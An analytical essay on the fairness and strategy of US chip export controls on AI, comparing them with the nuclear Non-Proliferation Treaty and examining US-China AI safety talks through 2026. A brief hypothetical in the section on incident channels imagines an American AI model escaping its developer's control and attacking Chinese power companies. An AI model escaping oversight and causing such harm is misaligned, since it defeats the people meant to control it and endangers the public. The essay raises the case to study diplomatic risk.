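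Even so, the conference's president said the language on Iran was a very important reason for the failure, and the American delegate said his government would have accepted the final draft. Resentment about disarmament therefore didn't cause the failure by itself. The treaty also remains in force. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, worries more about rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, because cooperation between superpowers has held the system together.

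In the closing session, Iran's delegate called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to give up their arsenals a manifest violation of the treaty. The American delegate called Iran a prolific violator. Each could have called the other a hypocrite, but both accusations of violating the treaty could still have been true.

### What a hypocrite may still demand

Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"). A doctor who smokes can be right that her patient should stop. But people who say "look who's talking" often mean, more reasonably, that the speaker has no business condemning them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in 2006 that critics can lose the standing to condemn an act, even if the condemnation is true, because they have done the same thing themselves or helped to bring the act about.

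R. Jay Wallace's 2010 explanation is that hypocrites protect themselves from the criticism they direct at others, and so treat their own interests as more important than other people's. That violates the idea that people have equal moral standing. Macalester Bell, among others, disputes that hypocrites lose a right to blame, arguing that their criticism can still be useful in some ways, such as by making its target think.

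Suppose each smoker in the boathouse adds a 1% chance of a fire every year. With the founder and the new member both smoking, the risk is about 2%. The founder is right that the new member should stop, and his own smoking only takes away his right to be indignant about it. If the new member answers that he will stop when the founder does, his demand is equally correct, but it doesn't make his own smoking any safer.

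Now suppose the founder confiscates the new member's cigarettes. This halves the risk to the people who sleep above the boathouse, just as it would if a non-smoker had done it. But the new member can still object that the rule shares the burden unfairly, because both of them caused the danger and only he has to give up his cigarettes. He could make this objection even if the founder had never scolded anyone.

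Because a chip control is more like confiscation than scolding, hypocrisy does little to show that the control is unjustified, though it may be evidence about motives. Hypocrisy is a bigger problem when the state needs someone's willing help. An American official who asks Malaysian customs officers to search for smuggled chips wants them to share a concern, and they may ask why her own country doesn't act on it. If Knopf is right about fairness, some officers will help less, even if they agree that smuggling is dangerous.

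Authority that comes from an office can also survive hypocrisy. A police officer who speeds on her days off can still fine other drivers, because the law gave her that power. The United States holds no such office over the Malaysian operator, so its case has to rest on the good the control does. The hypocrite's own conduct can weaken that kind of case more directly. If the founder smoked forty cigarettes a day in the boathouse and the new member smoked one, confiscating that one would hardly make anyone safer.

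### Controls without a bargain

The complaint about inequality is stronger against AI controls than against the NPT. The November rule limits how much computing power a Chinese company can rent abroad, while American developers may train on as many chips as they can buy. States that joined the NPT accepted its inequality, however reluctantly, and can withdraw, whereas the Chinese company and the Malaysian operator never agreed to the rule and have no way to withdraw from it.

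India before 2005 is the closest nuclear parallel, because it faced export restrictions it had never agreed to. But India could have ended them, and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, by joining the treaty and giving up nuclear weapons. A Chinese developer has no such option, since neither inspections nor better safeguards would exempt it from the November rule.

An offer like Article IV would also be harder to make for AI, because the same chips can train a model that reads X-rays and a model that finds ways into a hospital's computers. A reactor is at least distinct from a bomb, even though some plants that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material. States could instead offer access to finished models with safeguards, or rent out chips under supervision. Access to finished models would leave the restricted country a customer, which is roughly what South Korea complained about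 when the United States asked it to do without its own fuel plants.

The charge of a broken promise is the weakest, because the United States never promised anything. It would be stronger if officials told other countries that the controls provide time for caution, as Anthropic has argued about an American lead. People who accepted delays for that reason could then complain if American companies used the time to go faster.

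American officials have partly protected themselves from the charge of hypocrisy by being frank. A government isn't hypocritical if it restricts chips to stay ahead and says so. The charge is justified when a government tells others that very capable models are too dangerous to spread while encouraging its own companies to build more capable ones. It can avoid the charge by dropping the safety justification, but then it needs another reason that the Malaysian operator should accept.

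### When the holder claims to be safer

A government accused of hypocrisy can also reply that the two cases differ because it is less dangerous with the technology than the people it restricts. Similarly, a surgeon isn't being hypocritical when she refuses to let visitors handle her scalpels.

Nye gives the clearest historical example. People debating in 1939 whether the United States should invent the atomic bomb might have said that everyone should have it or nobody should. But if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get it, they might have wanted Roosevelt to get it first. Most people would probably agree. Yet a country can be much safer than Nazi Germany and still not be safe, and the United States remains the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war.

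The NPT doesn't depend on this argument. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb by the end of 1966, and the treaty didn't require evidence that Mao's government would be careful with it. The cutoff date limited the number of nuclear-weapon states to five, which is useful if each new owner adds to the danger. That reasoning applies only partly to AI. Another careless developer does add to the danger, but the leading developer creates a further danger because it is the first to develop each new dangerous capability, and others can then learn from its models through distillation.

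Anyone who makes the safer-holder argument for an AI control therefore has to compare more than safeguards. The figures that Anthropic cites on malicious requests are the right kind of evidence, although they come from a US government test and a company with a stake in the answer. They also need to be weighed against what each model can do. Take two imaginary developers. Criminals get past the leader's safeguards in 1% of attempts and past the follower's in 8%, but the leader's model could help them do ten times as much harm. Counting the harm from the follower's model as 1, the average harm per attempt is

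leader: 0.01 × 10 = 0.10

follower: 0.08 × 1 = 0.08.

The leader is much more careful but still slightly more dangerous. However, if the follower caught up without improving its safeguards, its figure would rise to 0.08 × 10 = 0.80. On these numbers there is a good case for slowing the follower down, but none for assuming that the leader may carry on as before. Evidence that a safer holder may deny a technology to others doesn't automatically show that it may keep the technology itself. To defend that as well, a government would have to show that the benefits of its companies' models justify the danger they pose, or that stopping would put a more careless developer in the lead.

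It also matters who would be safer. An American developer might guard its models very well against criminals and also sell them to the American military. Its lead could reassure a villager threatened by an engineered virus, but couldn't be expected to reassure a Chinese citizen worried about war. Nye's conditions were meant to address this problem by asking nuclear states to limit their purposes to self-defence and to help keep other countries independent. A state that seeks lasting dominance through AI couldn't meet the equivalent conditions, however good its safeguards were.

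Restricted states have reason to ask for more than assurances on this point, because a safer holder's promises are worth little if nobody can enforce them. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States assured it in 1994 that they would respect its borders, but Russia later invaded. Nye (2022) still thought that all countries would gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from their own arsenals.

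If a government believed the safety argument, it would hold its own companies to the safety tests it set for others, and an American company that failed them would also have to wait for its chips.

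## Whether suspicion of motives stops rivals cooperating on safety

A government that restricts foreigners' chips and spares its own companies may one day need its rival's help to contain a dangerous model. Critics of unilateral AI controls argue that the rival will remember the restriction and refuse. If so, strategic self-interest makes the world less safe even if it has no bearing on whether the control was permissible. This objection is a prediction about how governments behave, and it has four steps:

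1. The rival reads the control as containment, an attempt to keep it weak.
2. It therefore discounts the safety reason for the control.
3. When the same government later proposes a safety measure, the rival suspects another attempt to gain an advantage.
4. It rejects the measure, withholds information or retaliates.

Rivals who suspect each other's motives might still cooperate on safety. A Chinese official might see the chip rules as containment and still believe American warnings about engineered pathogens, since a country seeking an advantage can be right about a danger. She might also doubt the warnings and still want a direct line to Washington, because people may want a way to reach someone they distrust.

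### Offers from an enemy

Psychologists have tested part of this chain in studies of *reactive devaluation*, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a survey of pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area during the Cold War. Interviewers described a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons and varied only who they said had proposed it. Of those told it came from President Ronald Reagan, 90% thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly, compared with 80% of those told it came from unnamed policy analysts and 44% of those told it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

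Gorbachev really had proposed something similar. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, his January 1986 plan began with a 50% cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. He thought Reagan might accept it, and according to one account, he used it to trap his own generals into supporting deep cuts. Some of those pedestrians were probably undervaluing a sincere offer.

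A Soviet leader was unlikely to propose a plan that was bad for the Soviet Union, so it was reasonable for respondents to treat his name as some evidence about whom the plan favoured. The discount becomes a bias when it is larger than that evidence warrants, and the survey can't show how much of the drop from 90% to 44% was excessive.

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies run during an ongoing conflict. In one, Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by the Israeli government less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan less favourably when they thought it came from the other side.

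The second study also found that Jewish "hawks", who opposed concessions, thought a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for the Palestinians, while Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks shared the government's nationality but not its aims, which suggests that people discount proposals from anyone they don't trust to share their aims. By that reasoning, a Chinese official might respond differently to the same safety proposal if it came from American scientists rather than the Commerce Department.

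The third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. Vague terms leave the most room for this. For example, people might see a promise to report any "serious incident" as a reasonable precaution when a friend proposes it, but suspect a rival of using it to get secrets.

Accusations of hypocrisy can also weaken support for a policy. The political scientists Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin (2024) showed Americans examples of their government criticising another country, sometimes with a reply that the United States had recently done something similar. The reply lowered approval of the American position and support for punishments such as sanctions. But the experiment surveyed the accused government's own citizens, and a rival government may react differently.

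None of these studies tests the critics' claim directly, because none compares an adversary that has imposed a self-interested control with one that hasn't. China and the United States were already rivals when the chip rules were issued in October 2022, and Chinese officials may by then have discounted American proposals so heavily that the rules made little difference. The participants were also ordinary people giving quick opinions, whereas diplomats can study a text for weeks and negotiate changes to it.

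### What China has said and done

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected sternly to American restrictions on the technology. The talks produced no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

Despite what looks like the predicted failure, Biden and Xi met in Lima that November and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two weeks later BIS tightened its chip rules again, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

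China's largest act of retaliation came on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. China said it would require licences for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Beijing justified these rules on national security grounds. Both governments suspended their new measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month. Ng reports that the trade truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

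China retaliated in both cases by restricting mineral exports, but it did not refuse to discuss safety. It has refused such discussions over other disputes, as in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Since Beijing is willing to suspend safety talks in protest, its decision to keep talking about AI while it complained about chips is stronger evidence that suspicion need not stop such talks.

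China's complaints have hardly changed. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington condemned three export control bills in Congress and told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, according to Vincent Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). The November rule on renting chips abroad drew two more protests within a day of its announcement. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that Washington had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security". He also accused it of interfering with normal cooperation between China and other countries.

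The Commerce Ministry went further, saying the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed and promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

These statements fit the start of the chain well, since Chinese officials read the controls as containment and treat "national security" as an excuse. It is harder to say that they discount the *safety* reason, because American officials have seldom given it.

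### Agreements between the complaints

Between the July and November protests, the two governments reached their broadest agreement on AI so far. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the United States proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

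US and Chinese negotiators left chip export controls out of their AI talks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Omitting this subject, the hardest one, made cooperation easier. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) places the discussion within the two countries' regular trade consultations, where the same officials also bargain over tariffs. A tariff dispute could easily delay work on incident alerts.

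Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match almost word for word except that the White House says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China says AI. The match suggests that diplomats settled the text together. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications.

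Xi seemed at least as interested in limits on AI as Trump. In The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi says that both countries have the ability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump wants to keep AI "exactly where it is". Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up. An account of how suspicion hurts safety should therefore consider its effect on American decisions as well as Beijing's.

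The two governments also disagree about who should make rules for AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it (Guo, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, Xinhua, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). This isn't a clear case of reactive devaluation, because the United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies that includes its allies, not to govern AI, and would probably have rejected the idea from anyone.

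The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on remote access took effect. China had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The article also mentions other safeguards without specifying them.

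This is an American official's account, given on television the next day, so it is weaker evidence than September's matching texts. If it is accurate, it extends the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general. Bessent insisted that competition had nothing to do with it. In the same interview he said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and that the United States had curtailed remote access to chips. He evidently saw no conflict between restricting China and reaching a safety agreement with it.

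### How much the agreements are worth

Rivals can cooperate on AI safety despite suspicion of each other's motives, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' prediction. But the two governments have agreed mostly on things that require little trust. A government can ignore a warning it receives through the incident channel, and it can promise to keep humans involved in military decisions without agreeing to let anyone check.

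Much of the September agreement also remained unfinished two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, the governments had not said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. They had also not announced a date for the dialogue's November round. If Beijing postpones a round and blames a chip rule, that will be stronger evidence for the critics than angry press conferences.

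Suspicion may do the most damage when one government contacts the other about an incident. Suppose an American model escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into Chinese power companies' computers. Washington calls Beijing to say the attack is an accident and asks for technical details to help stop it. Officials in Beijing then have hours to decide whether this is true or whether the United States is attacking them and wants to know how well the attack is working. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack.

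A record of self-interested controls could make the innocent explanation harder to believe. It probably wouldn't be the main consideration, because the officials would also look at what the model was doing and whether American networks were being damaged too. Still, a signed agreement is weak evidence that suspicion has done no harm, because suspicion could stop the agreement from working when it is needed.

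### What might have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe what the two governments would have agreed to if the United States had never restricted chips. They might have reached the same agreement two years earlier, allowed each other's experts to test their models, or agreed on nothing.

Some American officials think the controls probably help safety cooperation, because they preserve a lead that gives China a reason to negotiate. In May 2026 Bessent said he did not think there would be any discussions with China on AI if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He expected the United States to put its own practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world".

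The timing gives this view little support. BIS loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026, the presidents discussed AI in the months that followed, and BIS tightened its rules only after the September agreement. Beijing could have been responding to the controls that remained, or hoping to prevent new ones. But a shared security risk would explain the timing at least as well. New models had become much better at finding security flaws, which put both Chinese and American banks at risk, and Bessent was helping American banks patch their systems when he spoke about the talks.

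Bessent's remark also concerns the American lead, which doesn't depend on chip controls alone. Better researchers or more money could also give a country a lead. Crediting the controls with the talks would require showing that they produced a good part of the lead and that China agreed to talk because of it.

Historians have argued for decades about a similar claim, that Reagan's military build-up forced the Soviet Union to accept nuclear disarmament. Many Americans believed this after the Cold War. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner notes that the historian John Lewis Gaddis took a similar view, while former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, denied that American strength had overawed them. Both sides had reasons to remember events as they did, since Americans wanted credit for the treaties and Soviet leaders would not have wanted to admit giving in. If historians still disagree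 even though the archives are partly open, nobody should be confident about what moved Beijing ten weeks ago.

The same negotiations show that rivals can reach a safety agreement even when suspicion of motives is well founded. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) examines the talks that led to START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet strategic weapons. Both governments justified what they already wanted by appealing to "strategic stability", the idea that neither side should be tempted to strike first. The article argues that the United States successfully used this idea to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. On that account, any Soviet suspicion of American motives was justified, but the Soviet government still signed the treaty.

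### Whether Beijing means its complaint

China has an interest in calling the controls containment. If other governments agree, they may be slower to enforce the controls, which would make it easier for Chinese companies to get chips. Beijing would make this complaint whether or not it believed that American officials cared about safety, so the complaint is weak evidence of what it believes.

China's conduct in October 2025 adds to the doubt. Beijing condemns American "long-arm jurisdiction" over goods made abroad, but in its rare earth rules it claimed a similar power over foreign factories and gave a similar reason. Chinese officials could reply that they were only answering in kind, perhaps to show Washington what such controls are like, but Beijing still seems to object more to being subject to them than to the controls themselves.

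A government's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its statements. Beijing kept most of the licensed H200 chips out of mainland China, although Huawei had no chip to match them, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders". Beijing would have less reason to turn away good chips if it expected the United States to keep selling them. Its reluctance therefore suggests that it really does fear depending on American suppliers, though it may also simply want to protect Huawei from competition. These motives are as hard to separate as concerns about safety and market share are in Washington.

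If China's complaint about American motives is entirely strategic, the United States could not end it by being more sincere, because China would keep complaining as long as doing so helped. A credible safety justification could still make the complaint less persuasive to the governments of Malaysia and Brazil, which have less at stake and whose customs officers the United States needs to enforce the controls.

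### Promises that only a sincere state would make

To make its safety justification credible, a government needs to do something that a state seeking only an advantage would not do. Economists and political scientists call this a *costly signal*. Repeating the justification is not enough, because a state seeking only an advantage would say the same things.

Suppose two states restrict chips and say they are preventing a catastrophe, but one is sincere and the other seeks only an advantage. Both would benefit equally if a rival believed them, because the rival would then help catch smugglers and share warnings. If they can make the safety claim without giving anything up, both have the same reason to make it. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to believe either state.

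Now suppose that each state can offer to match the control with limits at home, so that its own companies must pass the same safety tests before they train larger models. This costs the sincere state 2, because it wanted most of those tests anyway. It costs the advantage-seeker 10, because its companies would lose the lead that the control was meant to give them. The results are

sincere state: 5 − 2 = 3

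advantage-seeker: 5 − 10 = −5.

Only the sincere state makes the offer, so a rival that sees the limits in force can conclude that the state is sincere.

Accepting the limits reveals a state's motives only because the two states would lose different amounts by doing so. If each stood to lose 4, the rival would learn nothing, since both would accept, and if each stood to lose 6, neither would. The value of being believed also matters. If it were 12, the advantage-seeker would accept the limits too and still gain 2. A state with a great deal to offer in return should therefore be more suspicious of its rival's generosity.

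A state that is sincere about safety may also refuse matching limits. Officials who believe that a large lead keeps the world safe would see great harm in such limits and reject them. Trump's reason for resisting a slowdown, that China would catch up, could reflect either that belief or a wish to win. Refusing matching limits is some evidence that a state seeks an advantage, but accepting them is stronger evidence that it is sincere.

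### Testing other offers

Governments could make several offers besides matching limits. The figures in this table are invented, like those above, and being believed is still worth 5. The advantage-seeker in the example mainly wants its companies to stay ahead of the rival's and to win customers abroad.

| Offer | Cost to the sincere state | Cost to the advantage-seeker | Who would make it |
|---|---|---|---|
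| Outside review that can only advise | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Outside review that can end the control | 2 | 8 | Only the sincere state |
| Expiry date that officials can extend themselves | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Exchange of testing methods | 1 | 2 | Both |
| Giving up chip sales to the rival | 3 | 3 | Both |
| Giving up exemptions for its own companies | 1 | 7 | Only the sincere state |

*Outside review* is a strong signal if the reviewers can see the secret evidence and lift a control that the evidence doesn't support. It is riskier for a government seeking advantage, which could lose the control altogether, than for a sincere one, which risks a leak or a mistaken verdict. The choice of reviewers matters as much as their powers. In the survey that Ross describes, the disarmament plan lost approval when it was attributed to Gorbachev, but regained more than three-quarters of that loss when it was attributed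 to unnamed analysts. A panel appointed by Washington alone would be unlikely to have that effect in Beijing.

An expiry date on a control signals a serious commitment only when renewal depends on someone the officials don't control, or on a published test that they could fail. Officials who can renew the control with a signature give up almost nothing by setting a date. The date may even be useful to a government seeking an advantage. The trade truce, for example, has to be renewed periodically, which gives each government a regular opportunity to demand something.

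*Shared safety research* is probably the easiest offer to arrange. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments already plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American think tank, suggests starting with technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. That is sensible when the governments distrust each other, but it also makes the exchange weak evidence of good faith, because a government seeking an advantage loses little by taking part and may learn something.

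Sharing safety work is still worthwhile between rivals who distrust each other. A better test for dangerous abilities makes models safer whatever the motives of the person who shared it, and engineers who have worked together will find it easier to judge whether an urgent warning is genuine. Sharing would be a stronger sign of good faith if the leading country gave up a commercial advantage by sharing safeguards, such as methods that would let a Chinese model refuse malicious requests as reliably as an American one.

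Whether giving up revenue persuades a rival depends on what the rival suspects. Beijing suspects containment, and a state that wants to hold China back will accept losing some sales. Refusing to sell H200s at any price would therefore seem to Beijing to confirm its suspicion. The refusal would be persuasive if Beijing thought Washington only wanted money, and it might impress an observer who had seen the 25% payment as a sign of greed.

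A government can instead give up gains that aren't necessary for the control to work, for instance by letting Malaysian cloud companies qualify for chips on the same terms as American ones. For American officials who worry only about diversion, this means some extra paperwork. Officials who wanted American companies to win those customers would give up much more. Unlike matching limits on training, it would not slow American developers, so even officials who think safety requires a lead could accept it.

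A signal also has to last. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule within four months of its publication, so a foreign government would be right to wonder whether the next president would keep a promise to review or relax the chip controls. A law would be harder to abandon than a regulation, and a treaty harder still.

Even a good signal may take time to persuade a suspicious rival. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join. American officials called it propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and would lose little by pausing. He kept the moratorium going for about eighteen months while the Americans went on testing, so the Soviet Union gave up more each month and the pause became harder to explain as propaganda.
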